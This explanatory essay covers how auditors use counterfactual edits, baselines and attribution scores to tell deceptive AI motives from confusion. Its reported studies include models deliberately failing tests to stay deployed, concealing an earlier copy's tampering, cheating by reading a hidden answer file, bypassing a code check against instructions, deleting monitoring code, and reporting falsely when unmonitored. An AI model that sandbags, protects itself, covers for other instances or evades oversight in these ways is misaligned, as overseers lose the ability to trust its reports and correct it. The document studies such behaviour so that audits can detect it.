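An auditor can find the passage that led to a bad answer without learning why it had that effect. A model might conceal a fact to mislead someone, because it has misread its instructions, or because it is copying behaviour from earlier in its context. The transcripts can look much the same, but the cause matters because clearer instructions would help a confused model and might not stop a deceptive one. The three causes would lead to different behaviour in other situations, so the auditor needs a comparison for which the expected results differ.

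In 2026, Aditya and Gerson, working in the MATS research programme, used what they call model forensics to separate deception from confusion in models that had done something worrying without being prompted to. They first read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, and list possible motives. They then test these motives with counterfactual edits, in which they change the prompt or environment and run the model again, and check the results with other methods. *Model Incrimination*, the ICML conference version, covers six environments. Since no one knows a model's true motives, it relies on agreement between independent experiments.

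### Misreading and imitation

One environment gives the model an arithmetic test and a document stating that any model scoring above 50% will lose its arithmetic knowledge instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 failed on purpose in 60.5% of runs. It might have been protecting itself, or it might have read the document as an instruction to do badly. Clarifying the user's wishes is a better test than deleting the threat, because a self-protecting model would still have a reason to fail. Without the threat, R1 should stop failing on either explanation. Aditya and Gerson labelled the threat as a note for developers and removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, among other changes, and the rate fell to 4.2%.

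In another environment, R1 takes an easy mathematics test and finds a note explaining that an earlier instance of R1 replaced the hard questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 must then say whether it noticed anything suspicious.

| Who tampered with the test | Reason | R1 conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier instance of R1 | to prevent use in weapons | 46.9% |
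| A whistleblowing developer | to prevent use in weapons | 7.4% |
| An earlier instance of R1 | for fun | 1.2% (1 of 86 runs) |

R1's reasoning often included remarks such as "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was mainly keeping to what its earlier self had done, rather than acting on ethical concerns about weapons.

The table only half supports this. Changing the tamperer removes most of the concealment, but changing the reason removes nearly all of it. As in the forest fire example, the explanation depends on the comparison, with the earlier instance corresponding to the lightning and the weapons to the oxygen. Comparison with the second row attributes the concealment to the tamperer's identity, while comparison with the third row attributes it to the reason. The table better supports the conclusion as an explanation of why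 R1 behaved differently from other models. When the developer replaced the earlier instance as the tamperer, R1's concealment rate fell to about a sixth of its original value, while the other models' rates fell by at most half.

### The funding email

In the most detailed case, the open model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files shows that its largest client uses the product to track an ethnic minority. The model can add a warning to the email, refuse the task, or improve the pitch without mentioning the surveillance. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 65% of runs, according to a second model acting as judge, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

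| Change to the situation | Disclosure rate | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | |
| Mundane content in the legal review | 0% | Why disclose anything, rather than just improve an email? |
| Surveillance of vehicles instead of people | 35% | What does the harm to people add to the other concerns? |
| No mention that the workflow is automated | 51% | What does the apparent lack of supervision add? |
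| A statement that investors face no risk | 54% | What does the danger to investors add? |
| A statement that the work is lawful | 56% | What does doubt about its legality add? |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% | Do these factors cover nearly all of the disclosure? |

The 0% disclosure rate shows that the surveillance material triggered the disclosures, but not which part of it mattered, because the mundane version removes the ethical, legal and financial worries all at once. The 35% rate isolates the ethical content better, and the 30-point drop is the largest from any single change. But ethics doesn't necessarily account for 30 of the 65 points, since the drop might have been larger or smaller with different worries left in the file.

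Effect sizes also depended on the story and the wording. In a variant where the surveillance helps to clear people off land for government building projects, a general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%. A statement citing particular laws cut it only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson don't know why the vaguer assurance reduced disclosure more.

They also kept the legal review the same and varied the email's recipient. The disclosure rate was 88% for the board, 65% for new investors, 56% for a company considering a purchase, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. They infer that the model was protecting people with money at stake, because a purely ethical objection to the surveillance would have produced more even rates.

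That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a person who objected to the surveillance on moral grounds might also feel more obliged to warn an investor than a landlord. Either way, the two findings are compatible. The vehicle version varies the client's conduct and keeps the reader the same, while the recipient test does the reverse. Harm to people can therefore be the largest factor in the first comparison even if the reader's stake is decisive in the second.

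The model's own explanations also varied with the alternatives it was given. When it had to justify each change to the email, it cited investor protection and legal compliance almost every time and ethics in 84% of cases, although the ethical edit had the largest effect. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. When it had to choose between protecting the recipient and holding the company to account, it chose the recipient in all 70 runs.

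### Causes that hide behind other causes

Moving the company in the story from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65% to 59%, which wasn't a significant change. Aditya and Gerson then tried the move again after removing the ethical and legal triggers, both with and without a line in the legal review noting that investor materials described the client's work only as "regional security services".

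| | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Starting from the top left, removing the line has no real effect, and changing the country takes off 5 points. Doing both takes off 15. This is close to overdetermination, where each of several factors is enough to produce the outcome, so removing only one changes little.

A Shapley value works better here than removing one factor at a time. With the bottom-right cell as the baseline, the country scores 16 if it changes first and 5 if it changes second, for an average of 10.5. The line scores 10 if it changes first and −1 if it changes second, for an average of 4.5. The scores add up to the full 15 points because the calculation also uses the two mixed cells.

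But you can't tell from the scores that either factor would be enough without the other. Suppose a light comes on if either of two switches is on, so that f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. With both switches on and a baseline of both off, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each switch 1/2. Oxygen and lightning also scored 1/2 each from the baseline (0, 0), although the fire needed both and the light needs only one switch.

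Preemption is harder to detect. It occurs when one cause produces the outcome and also cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, illustrate it with five neurons. Neuron C fires and stimulates D, which makes E fire. Neuron A also fires and would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. So C caused E to fire, even though E would have fired without C.

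Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Lewis followed the chain of dependence, in which E depends on D and D depends on C. Hitchcock proposed holding other factors at their actual values. B did not fire, and with B held silent, E depends on C. The same test does not count A as a cause, because E never depends on A while C and D keep their actual values. A rival account counts an event as a cause if it belongs to a smallest possible set of simultaneous events that would be enough for the effect. This account counts both switches as causes of the light coming on, which seems right, but it also counts A as a cause of E, which seems wrong.

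Lewis and Hitchcock both rely on what happens at B and D. If we look only at the inputs, E fires whenever A or C does, which is the same pattern as the light with two switches. We therefore could not distinguish the two arrangements by editing only A and C. An attribution from a baseline in which neither A nor C fires would give A half the credit, although A contributed nothing.

Suppose an agent hides a failed test to earn a good grade, and its prompt also contains an order to report success, which it would have obeyed if there had been no grade. Removing only the grade doesn't change the agent's behavior, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about grades. Removing the order from both versions of the prompt, then comparing behavior with and without the grade, would expose the motive. But removing the grade from both versions, then comparing behavior with and without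 the order, would make the order look like a cause too, even though it would have affected the agent only if there had been no grade.

To find out which one was at work, the auditor needs evidence from the middle of the run. Aditya and Gerson obtained some for R1 by rejecting and regenerating any sentence in its reasoning that discussed who had written the note. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. The table alone can't establish whether Myanmar, the country in the funding email, influenced the original disclosures or would have done so only once the other reasons were gone.

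### When an edit makes the behaviour disappear

The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever an edit removed fully explains the behaviour it stopped. The clarifications that stopped R1 from failing its arithmetic test also cut the rate of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%. Aditya and Gerson wrote that confusion almost entirely explained the behaviour of both models.

A critic from the team behind an earlier study of o3 disputed this in the replies to *Why did my model do that?*. The critic welcomed the experiments but thought the conclusion was wrong for o3, and warned against generalising from one model to another. The critic argued that some combination of edits can probably make almost any misbehaviour disappear. The critic added that models are good at reasoning their way to the conclusion that the user wanted what they did, so "it was only confused" could become a standing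 excuse.

The defenders answered that they hadn't searched for an edit that worked. They had designed the changes to affect only the confusion, never told the model not to fail, and developed them on R1 before trying them on o3. The earlier study had shown that o3 failed on purpose when its deployment was at stake and not when other things were, but its prompt included a sentence about deployment that might have caused the confusion. The defenders said that repeating the comparison without that sentence would change their minds.

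The critic had data from 200 samples per condition. Without the sentence, the original threat still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 points under a minimal prompt. Threats to deduct points or tighten European regulation had no significant effect. If o3 were reading any stated consequence as an instruction to fail, those threats should also have lowered its accuracy. The defenders accepted that this answered their objection and called their conclusion about o3 an oversight. The critic claimed only that some of o3's behaviour came from a wish to be deployed.

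The behaviour may have required both the unclear instructions and the threat. A model with a motive to be deployed might fail on purpose only when the instructions leave it an excuse. Clarifying them would then stop the behaviour without showing that the motive was absent. When an edit stops the behaviour, this is good evidence against deception only if we would expect a deceptive model to continue despite the edit.

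When Aditya and Gerson's edit simply told R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. In one trace, R1 acknowledged the request and then planned to get half the answers wrong so that it would be deployed. Aditya and Gerson concluded that the edit hadn't removed the confusion. They may be right, but a model that wanted to be deployed could have written the same thing. If investigators can count any unwelcome result as a failed edit, they can protect a favoured explanation indefinitely, so they should decide beforehand what would show that the edit had worked.

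### Thousands of small investigations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this kind of experiment. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and another model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. Most of the prompts come from real users. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 counterfactual edits, collects 30 new responses for each, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

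In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 responses. In another investigation, closer to an auditor's concerns, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

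Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read a model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the chance that a given edit would change the behaviour, working either from the transcript alone or from the transcript and one of the tools.

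None of the tools helped. The researchers scored the estimates by how often a true claim got a higher probability than a false one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across several settings and 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

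Karvonen and colleagues describe limits to the result. The tools could only read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment. Researchers don't need to predict the effect of an edit they can make, so the test is a proxy for harder cases where no clean edit exists. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and a plan to fool a grader might leave clearer signs in the activations.

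CHIVE's rules also favour causes that work alone. A claim counts as true if an edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the edit moved it by at most 15. In the funding-email case, the claim about the mundane file would count as true, the ethical edit would fall between the two thresholds, and the claim about the country would count as false. Labelling the country claim false would be correct for that edit but misleading about the country's role. A filter also discards edits that change several things at once, and those were the edits that revealed the country's effect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses CHIVE to make training data, applies a similar rule to only about a third of its 5,000 or so edits.

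Asking the model to predict its own behaviour may not add much. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own responses, and the predictions improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model draws on private knowledge of itself.

Karvonen and colleagues' blog post extends the point to claims about what a model believed. Anthropic's published safety assessments include, for example, the claim that a model saw its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this is reassuring only because it suggests the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought that was illegitimate. The claim therefore depends on an unstated comparison with a run in which the model considers the bypass illegitimate, and someone has to test what the model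 does in that run. Activations recorded after the act are even weaker evidence, because a model may represent a past deception without having planned it. Until the tools improve, the researchers would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

### Tests that the model takes to be real

The funding-email experiments compare one artificial situation with another. Kimi K2.5 may have disclosed the surveillance partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If so, that influence was probably present in every version of the story. Comparing the input with the baseline would then not reveal it, because the comparison only shows the effects of features that differ between them. To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, an auditor needs to compare the test with a situation that the model takes to be real.

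Aditya and Gerson searched the model's reasoning for mentions of a possible test and found them in fewer than 10% of runs. The model behaved nearly identically in those runs and the rest, so they concluded that it had noticed the artificial setting without trying to game the result. They still left those runs out of the analysis.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers observed the model's suspicion rather than inducing it. Runs with and without the remark may differ in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing so. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. In 100 test runs, it suspects a test in 90 but mentions this in only 45. The auditor sees about 2 cases of sabotage, or 2%. Excluding the 45 runs in which the agent mentions its suspicion raises the rate to 3.6%, still far below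 the 20% the auditor should expect in real use.

The right comparison is hard to create because an edit that makes a test look less like a test usually changes something else. In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, Kimi K2 Thinking must find a secret number from unreliable hints, and can cheat by reading the file containing it. Presenting the task as a casual guessing game instead of a serious assessment lowered the cheating rate from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop of about 20 points may therefore understate the effect of removing the assessment, and a guessing game still has no real consequences.

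Gerson and Aditya warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that an environment can be contrived in many ways. Karvonen and colleagues give unspoken evaluation awareness as an example of a cause with no clean edit. For causes that nobody can change directly, Gerson and Aditya suggest making several unrelated edits that should each affect the model's belief, checking in its reasoning that they did, and seeing whether the behaviour moves in the same direction each time. The check on the model's reasoning is the weak step for evaluation awareness, because a model that keeps its suspicions out of its reasoning would pass it.

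## How an auditor can choose and report a baseline

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by model forensics researchers, gives the example of a company that catches its coding agent deleting the code that monitors it. The agent might have been trying to make the system faster or to escape oversight. The auditor needs a baseline that helps distinguish between these explanations. A blank prompt or an average of past runs is unlikely to do this.

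### From a suspicion to a comparison

The arguments about baselines suggest a procedure:

1. Name the suspected explanation and its most plausible innocent rival. For a false report, these might be that the agent expected nobody to check, and that it misunderstood what counted as success.
2. Find a change to the situation for which the two explanations predict different behaviour. If both predict that the false reports will stop, the comparison can't separate them, however large the effect.
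3. Hold everything else fixed. An edit can remove only part of the intended factor, or change something else by accident. A second factor can also hide the effect, so it helps to repeat the comparison with that factor absent.
4. Check that the baseline gets a different decision, if the question is why the model made one decision rather than another. When the auditor is testing a suspicion, however, an unchanged decision is a finding. If the model had also hired the woman who lifts well, that would have been evidence against discrimination, and no reason to look for another baseline.
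5. Check that the model handles both inputs normally. They don't have to be common, but they should be situations that could arise. An agent also needs an honest way to finish the task, because an impossible task can make any agent look bad.
6. Run the comparison directly where possible. If two inputs differ in one feature, the difference between their outputs needs no rule for sharing credit. When there are too many features to test, attribution scores can suggest which to try first.
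7. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable baselines and report each result separately, since an average can hide effects that point in opposite directions.

A case study in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes a similar approach. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming mistake, to a code library and then save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It might have been avoiding work, or it might have thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When the researchers described the situation to it in the third person, it never said that the errors should stay, though it should sometimes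 have said so if it had misunderstood the task.

It was harder to tell whether the model knew that the developer would object. The researchers expected a model that knew this to hide its cheating, so they let it choose how much of its work to send for review. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the work properly. It may have seen nothing wrong with the shortcut, but it may also have suspected a test, found the review options confusing, or been willing to cheat but not to hide it.

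The researchers advise changing one's mind only slightly when a prediction fails, because the experiment may be at fault. A negative result would count for more if the auditor knew that the test detects bad motives when they are present. The researchers suggest practising on pairs of cases with the same bad action but different causes. In a rough version they tried, an agent repaying a friend sends money to an address that is one letter off. In one case, the agent had a second instruction to send money there. In the other, it did the job properly, and the researchers later changed the address throughout its record. An auditor who can't distinguish these two cases using their comparisons has little reason to trust those comparisons in a real incident.

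### Baselines for four suspicions

The table applies the procedure to four suspicions. The last two columns give the mistake an auditor risks by using a common default instead.

| Suspicion | Innocent rival | Suitable baseline | Error from an empty input | Error from an average of past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by sex | The applicant lacks a qualification | The same applicant with the sex changed | If zero is the code for "woman", a woman's sex always scores zero | If most past applicants are men, a hired man's sex gets a small score |
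| Hidden trigger | The model handles all requests of this kind badly | The same prompt with an ordinary phrase in place of the suspected trigger | A blank prompt removes the request too, so the trigger may have to share the credit | Past prompts also differ in topic and length, which obscures the trigger's effect |
| Deception when unmonitored | The instructions are ambiguous | The same task under monitoring, with clear instructions in both versions | The agent has no task left to report on | If past runs were unmonitored too, the lack of monitoring scores zero |
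| Good behaviour only in tests | The test task differs from real work in some other way | The same task in a setting that the model takes to be real | A bare prompt may itself look like a test | If all past cases are tests, looking like a test scores zero |

An auditor can use a baseline to identify a hidden trigger only after seeing a bad output. The model in *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* shows no sign of a problem in its behaviour without its trigger, so if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, there is no bad output to explain. An auditor who does have a bad output can replace the prompt one piece at a time, the approach that did best in the "Bumfuzzle" test. The auditor can then check the suspected trigger separately by putting it into unrelated prompts.

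Test-dependent behaviour is harder because nobody has a reliable way to build its baseline, and it affects the other audits of agents too. Alignment evaluations have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not only what it can do, according to *Investigating models for misalignment* from the UK's AI Security Institute. An auditor who can't create a convincingly real setting should limit the conclusion, for example to "no false reports in situations that the agent may have recognized as tests", which is a much weaker finding than "no false reports".

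### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers can show how much the choice of baseline matters when auditing whether an agent deceives when unmonitored. An agent has run software tests, a few of which failed, and must report the results. The auditor varies two features of the prompt. U is 1 if the prompt tells the agent it is unmonitored and 0 if it tells the agent it is monitored. A is 1 if the instructions are ambiguous about what counts as a pass and 0 if they are clear. The output f(U, A) is the share of runs in which the agent files a false report.

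| | Monitored (U = 0) | Unmonitored (U = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions (A = 0) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguous instructions (A = 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The incident that led to the audit happened at (1, 1), with ambiguous instructions and no monitoring. From the baseline (0, 0), U adds 0.45 if it changes first and 0.05 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. A adds 0.50 if it changes first and 0.10 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. An auditor who stopped there would report that ambiguity mattered slightly more than the lack of monitoring.

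| Situation explained | Baseline | Score for U | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 90% (0, 1), 10% (0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0 |

The second row makes the lack of monitoring look unimportant, because ambiguity alone already produces false reports in 55% of runs and the lack of monitoring can't add much to that. This baseline still looks like good practice, since it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the incident as it was. The third row averages over past runs, assuming that all of them were monitored and that nine in ten had ambiguous instructions. It makes the lack of monitoring look almost as unimportant as the second row does.

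The last comparison is the one that bears on deception, and it does not include the incident. When the instructions are clear, removing monitoring raises the rate of false reports from 0.05 to 0.50. An agent that was only confused about what counts as a pass should report falsely about equally often with or without monitoring, whereas an agent that lies when it expects no check should do so more often without it.

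Both findings belong in the report. On the ambiguous task, monitoring would probably not have prevented the incident, but when the instructions are clear, the agent behaves very differently if it is unmonitored. The developer needs to know both because clarifying the instructions alone would only lower the rate from 0.60 to 0.50, and adding monitoring alone would only lower it to 0.55, while doing both would lower it to 0.05.

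The 0.45 still doesn't prove deception. The agent might take "unmonitored" to mean that nobody will read the report, and so write it less carefully. An auditor can check this by looking at errors in the other direction. A careless agent should sometimes report that a test failed when it passed, while a deceptive agent's errors should mostly make it look successful.

Sampling error matters too. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.45 would run from about 0.34 to 0.56. The interval around the 0.05 would run from about −0.09 to 0.19, so the auditor couldn't tell whether monitoring made any difference under ambiguous instructions. The auditor would need roughly 750 runs per condition to distinguish an observed difference of 0.05 from zero.

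### What to put in the report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They hold that dependence on the baseline is "the correct behaviour" of attribution methods, and becomes a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only possible ones. The items also apply to an audit for deception, but each needs an addition.

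| Item | What the checklist covers | What an audit for deception should add |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output explained | The tools and system prompt, and the rule for judging a report false |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | The exact wording of each edited passage |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution | The suspected and innocent explanations, what each predicts, and who chose the baseline |
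| R4 | How the method fills in absent features | Whether the edit deletes a passage, replaces it or contradicts it |
| R5 | The path, or the order in which features change | The rate of the behaviour for every combination tested |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties hold | A statement that these properties don't establish a motive |
| R7 | Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | The number of runs per condition, and any runs left out |
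| R8 | Checks on a randomized model or randomized data | An irrelevant edit, and a case with a known motive |
| R9 | Measures of accuracy and stability | The result of running the edit directly, and of rewording it |
| R10 | Known ways for the method to fail | Evaluation awareness, backup causes and interactions |

The addition to R4 is easy to overlook. Deleting a sentence that says nobody is watching leaves the agent to guess whether anyone is, while replacing it with one that says someone is watching removes that uncertainty. These edits are different baselines, although an auditor could describe both as "removing the unmonitored condition".

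R3 has the largest gap. A sample report from Sarpong and Commey explains a credit-risk model with 14 features. It gives the training data, represented by 1,000 samples, as the reference distribution, and notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The reporting is careful enough that someone with the model could repeat the calculation, but it doesn't state what anyone wanted to know. Sarpong and Commey put the baseline in a block called "Specifying the Question", although a reader can't always work out the question from the baseline. Their checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, so there is room to add an item for the contrast.

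In addition to the ten items, an auditor can report what only an interpretability tool revealed separately from what anyone could learn by reading the transcript, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much the tool contributed. The auditor should also keep the transcript and a copy of the agent's files, since nobody can rerun an incident without them. If the agent used live websites or other outside services, these records may not be enough, and another model may have to simulate the services' responses.

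Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when a key condition fails. In the constructed example, a new version of the agent or a change to its monitoring notice would require another run.

### Who should choose

Developers know their systems best and can often tell whether an input is realistic, but their interests may conflict with the audit. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, an audited party that supplies the reference data can influence the result. Bordt and colleagues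 advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions with data she chooses, which she can do without seeing the code.

Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the leading AI companies. They want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not just validate an approach the company picked. An auditor who depends on the company for money also has a conflict of interest, so they want auditors to disclose financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Even an independent auditor can only compare what the company makes available. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

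A regulator could set the comparison for everyone. The CFPB does this loosely by accepting two comparison groups for credit denials. Its commentary also lets lenders calculate the group averages while developing the scoring system, and averages that predate an application are harder to tailor to one applicant. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice may list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. Such rules suit large numbers of similar decisions, but a regulator probably could not specify the right baseline for a trigger that nobody has found.

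Merrick and Taly would give the choice of baseline to the person receiving the explanation, and European law offers that person some support. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision, and that it could be appropriate to say how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

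That kind of explanation is contrastive, but someone still has to choose the change. In a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 changes for each individual that would have reversed the model's decision. An affected person is unlikely to know which of these to ask about, and a user who receives a false report from an agent may never find out that there is a reason to ask.

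The work of choosing a baseline should probably be divided. The affected person, or a regulator on behalf of people who can't ask, should set the question, and the auditor should choose the inputs that express it. The developer should be able to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend, and to propose further baselines. The auditor can report the developer's comparisons next to the original ones.

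### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

An independent auditor can still mislead people by trying many comparisons and reporting only the most striking. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, system prompt, question and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have selected and reported analyses that showed a consistent effect in three model families.

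Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In the preregistered plan, an auditor would specify the baselines, the wording of each edit, the number of runs, how to treat refusals, and the result that would count against the suspicion. The auditor could also include rules for changing the plan, such as switching to harder tasks chosen beforehand if the agent almost never files a false report in any condition.

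Critics object that fixed plans miss problems nobody foresaw. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles. Changing the prompt did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. An auditor who had committed to a list of prompt edits would not have discovered this.

Vaccaro answers that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. An auditor can try anything at first, then choose the most promising comparison, register it and test it on new data. In model forensics, reading the model's reasoning can serve as the exploratory stage, as can CHIVE's screening. The second stage counts as confirmation only if the auditor specifies the test before seeing its results. New runs of the original prompt protect only against sampling chance, so the auditor should also include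 new scenarios.

Models are so easy to run that an auditor could secretly test hundreds of comparisons and register the one with the most favorable result. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, though a dishonest researcher could leave some out. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking discoveries by AI research agents, also sets a fixed allowance for error. Every confirmatory audit that someone starts uses up part of it, even if they never finish the audit. An auditor who abandons an unwelcome result therefore has less of the allowance left for the next attempt.

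The same protocol requires researchers to set the smallest improvement that would be useful, and the lower end of the confidence interval must be at least that large. An auditor could apply this rule to a difference between two conditions. If the auditor in the constructed example had registered a minimum difference of 0.20, the effect of monitoring under clear instructions would pass, because the lower end of its interval is 0.34.

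An auditor can change a registered plan as long as the changes are visible. During the audit in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the researchers logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and stopped and redid four defective launches. With so many amendments, readers need to know which ones came after the researchers saw results.

Auditors also have to keep the developer from learning the baseline in advance and preparing for the comparison. They can deposit the plan with a third party before the audit and publish it with the findings. The deposit date then shows that they didn't choose the baseline to fit the results.
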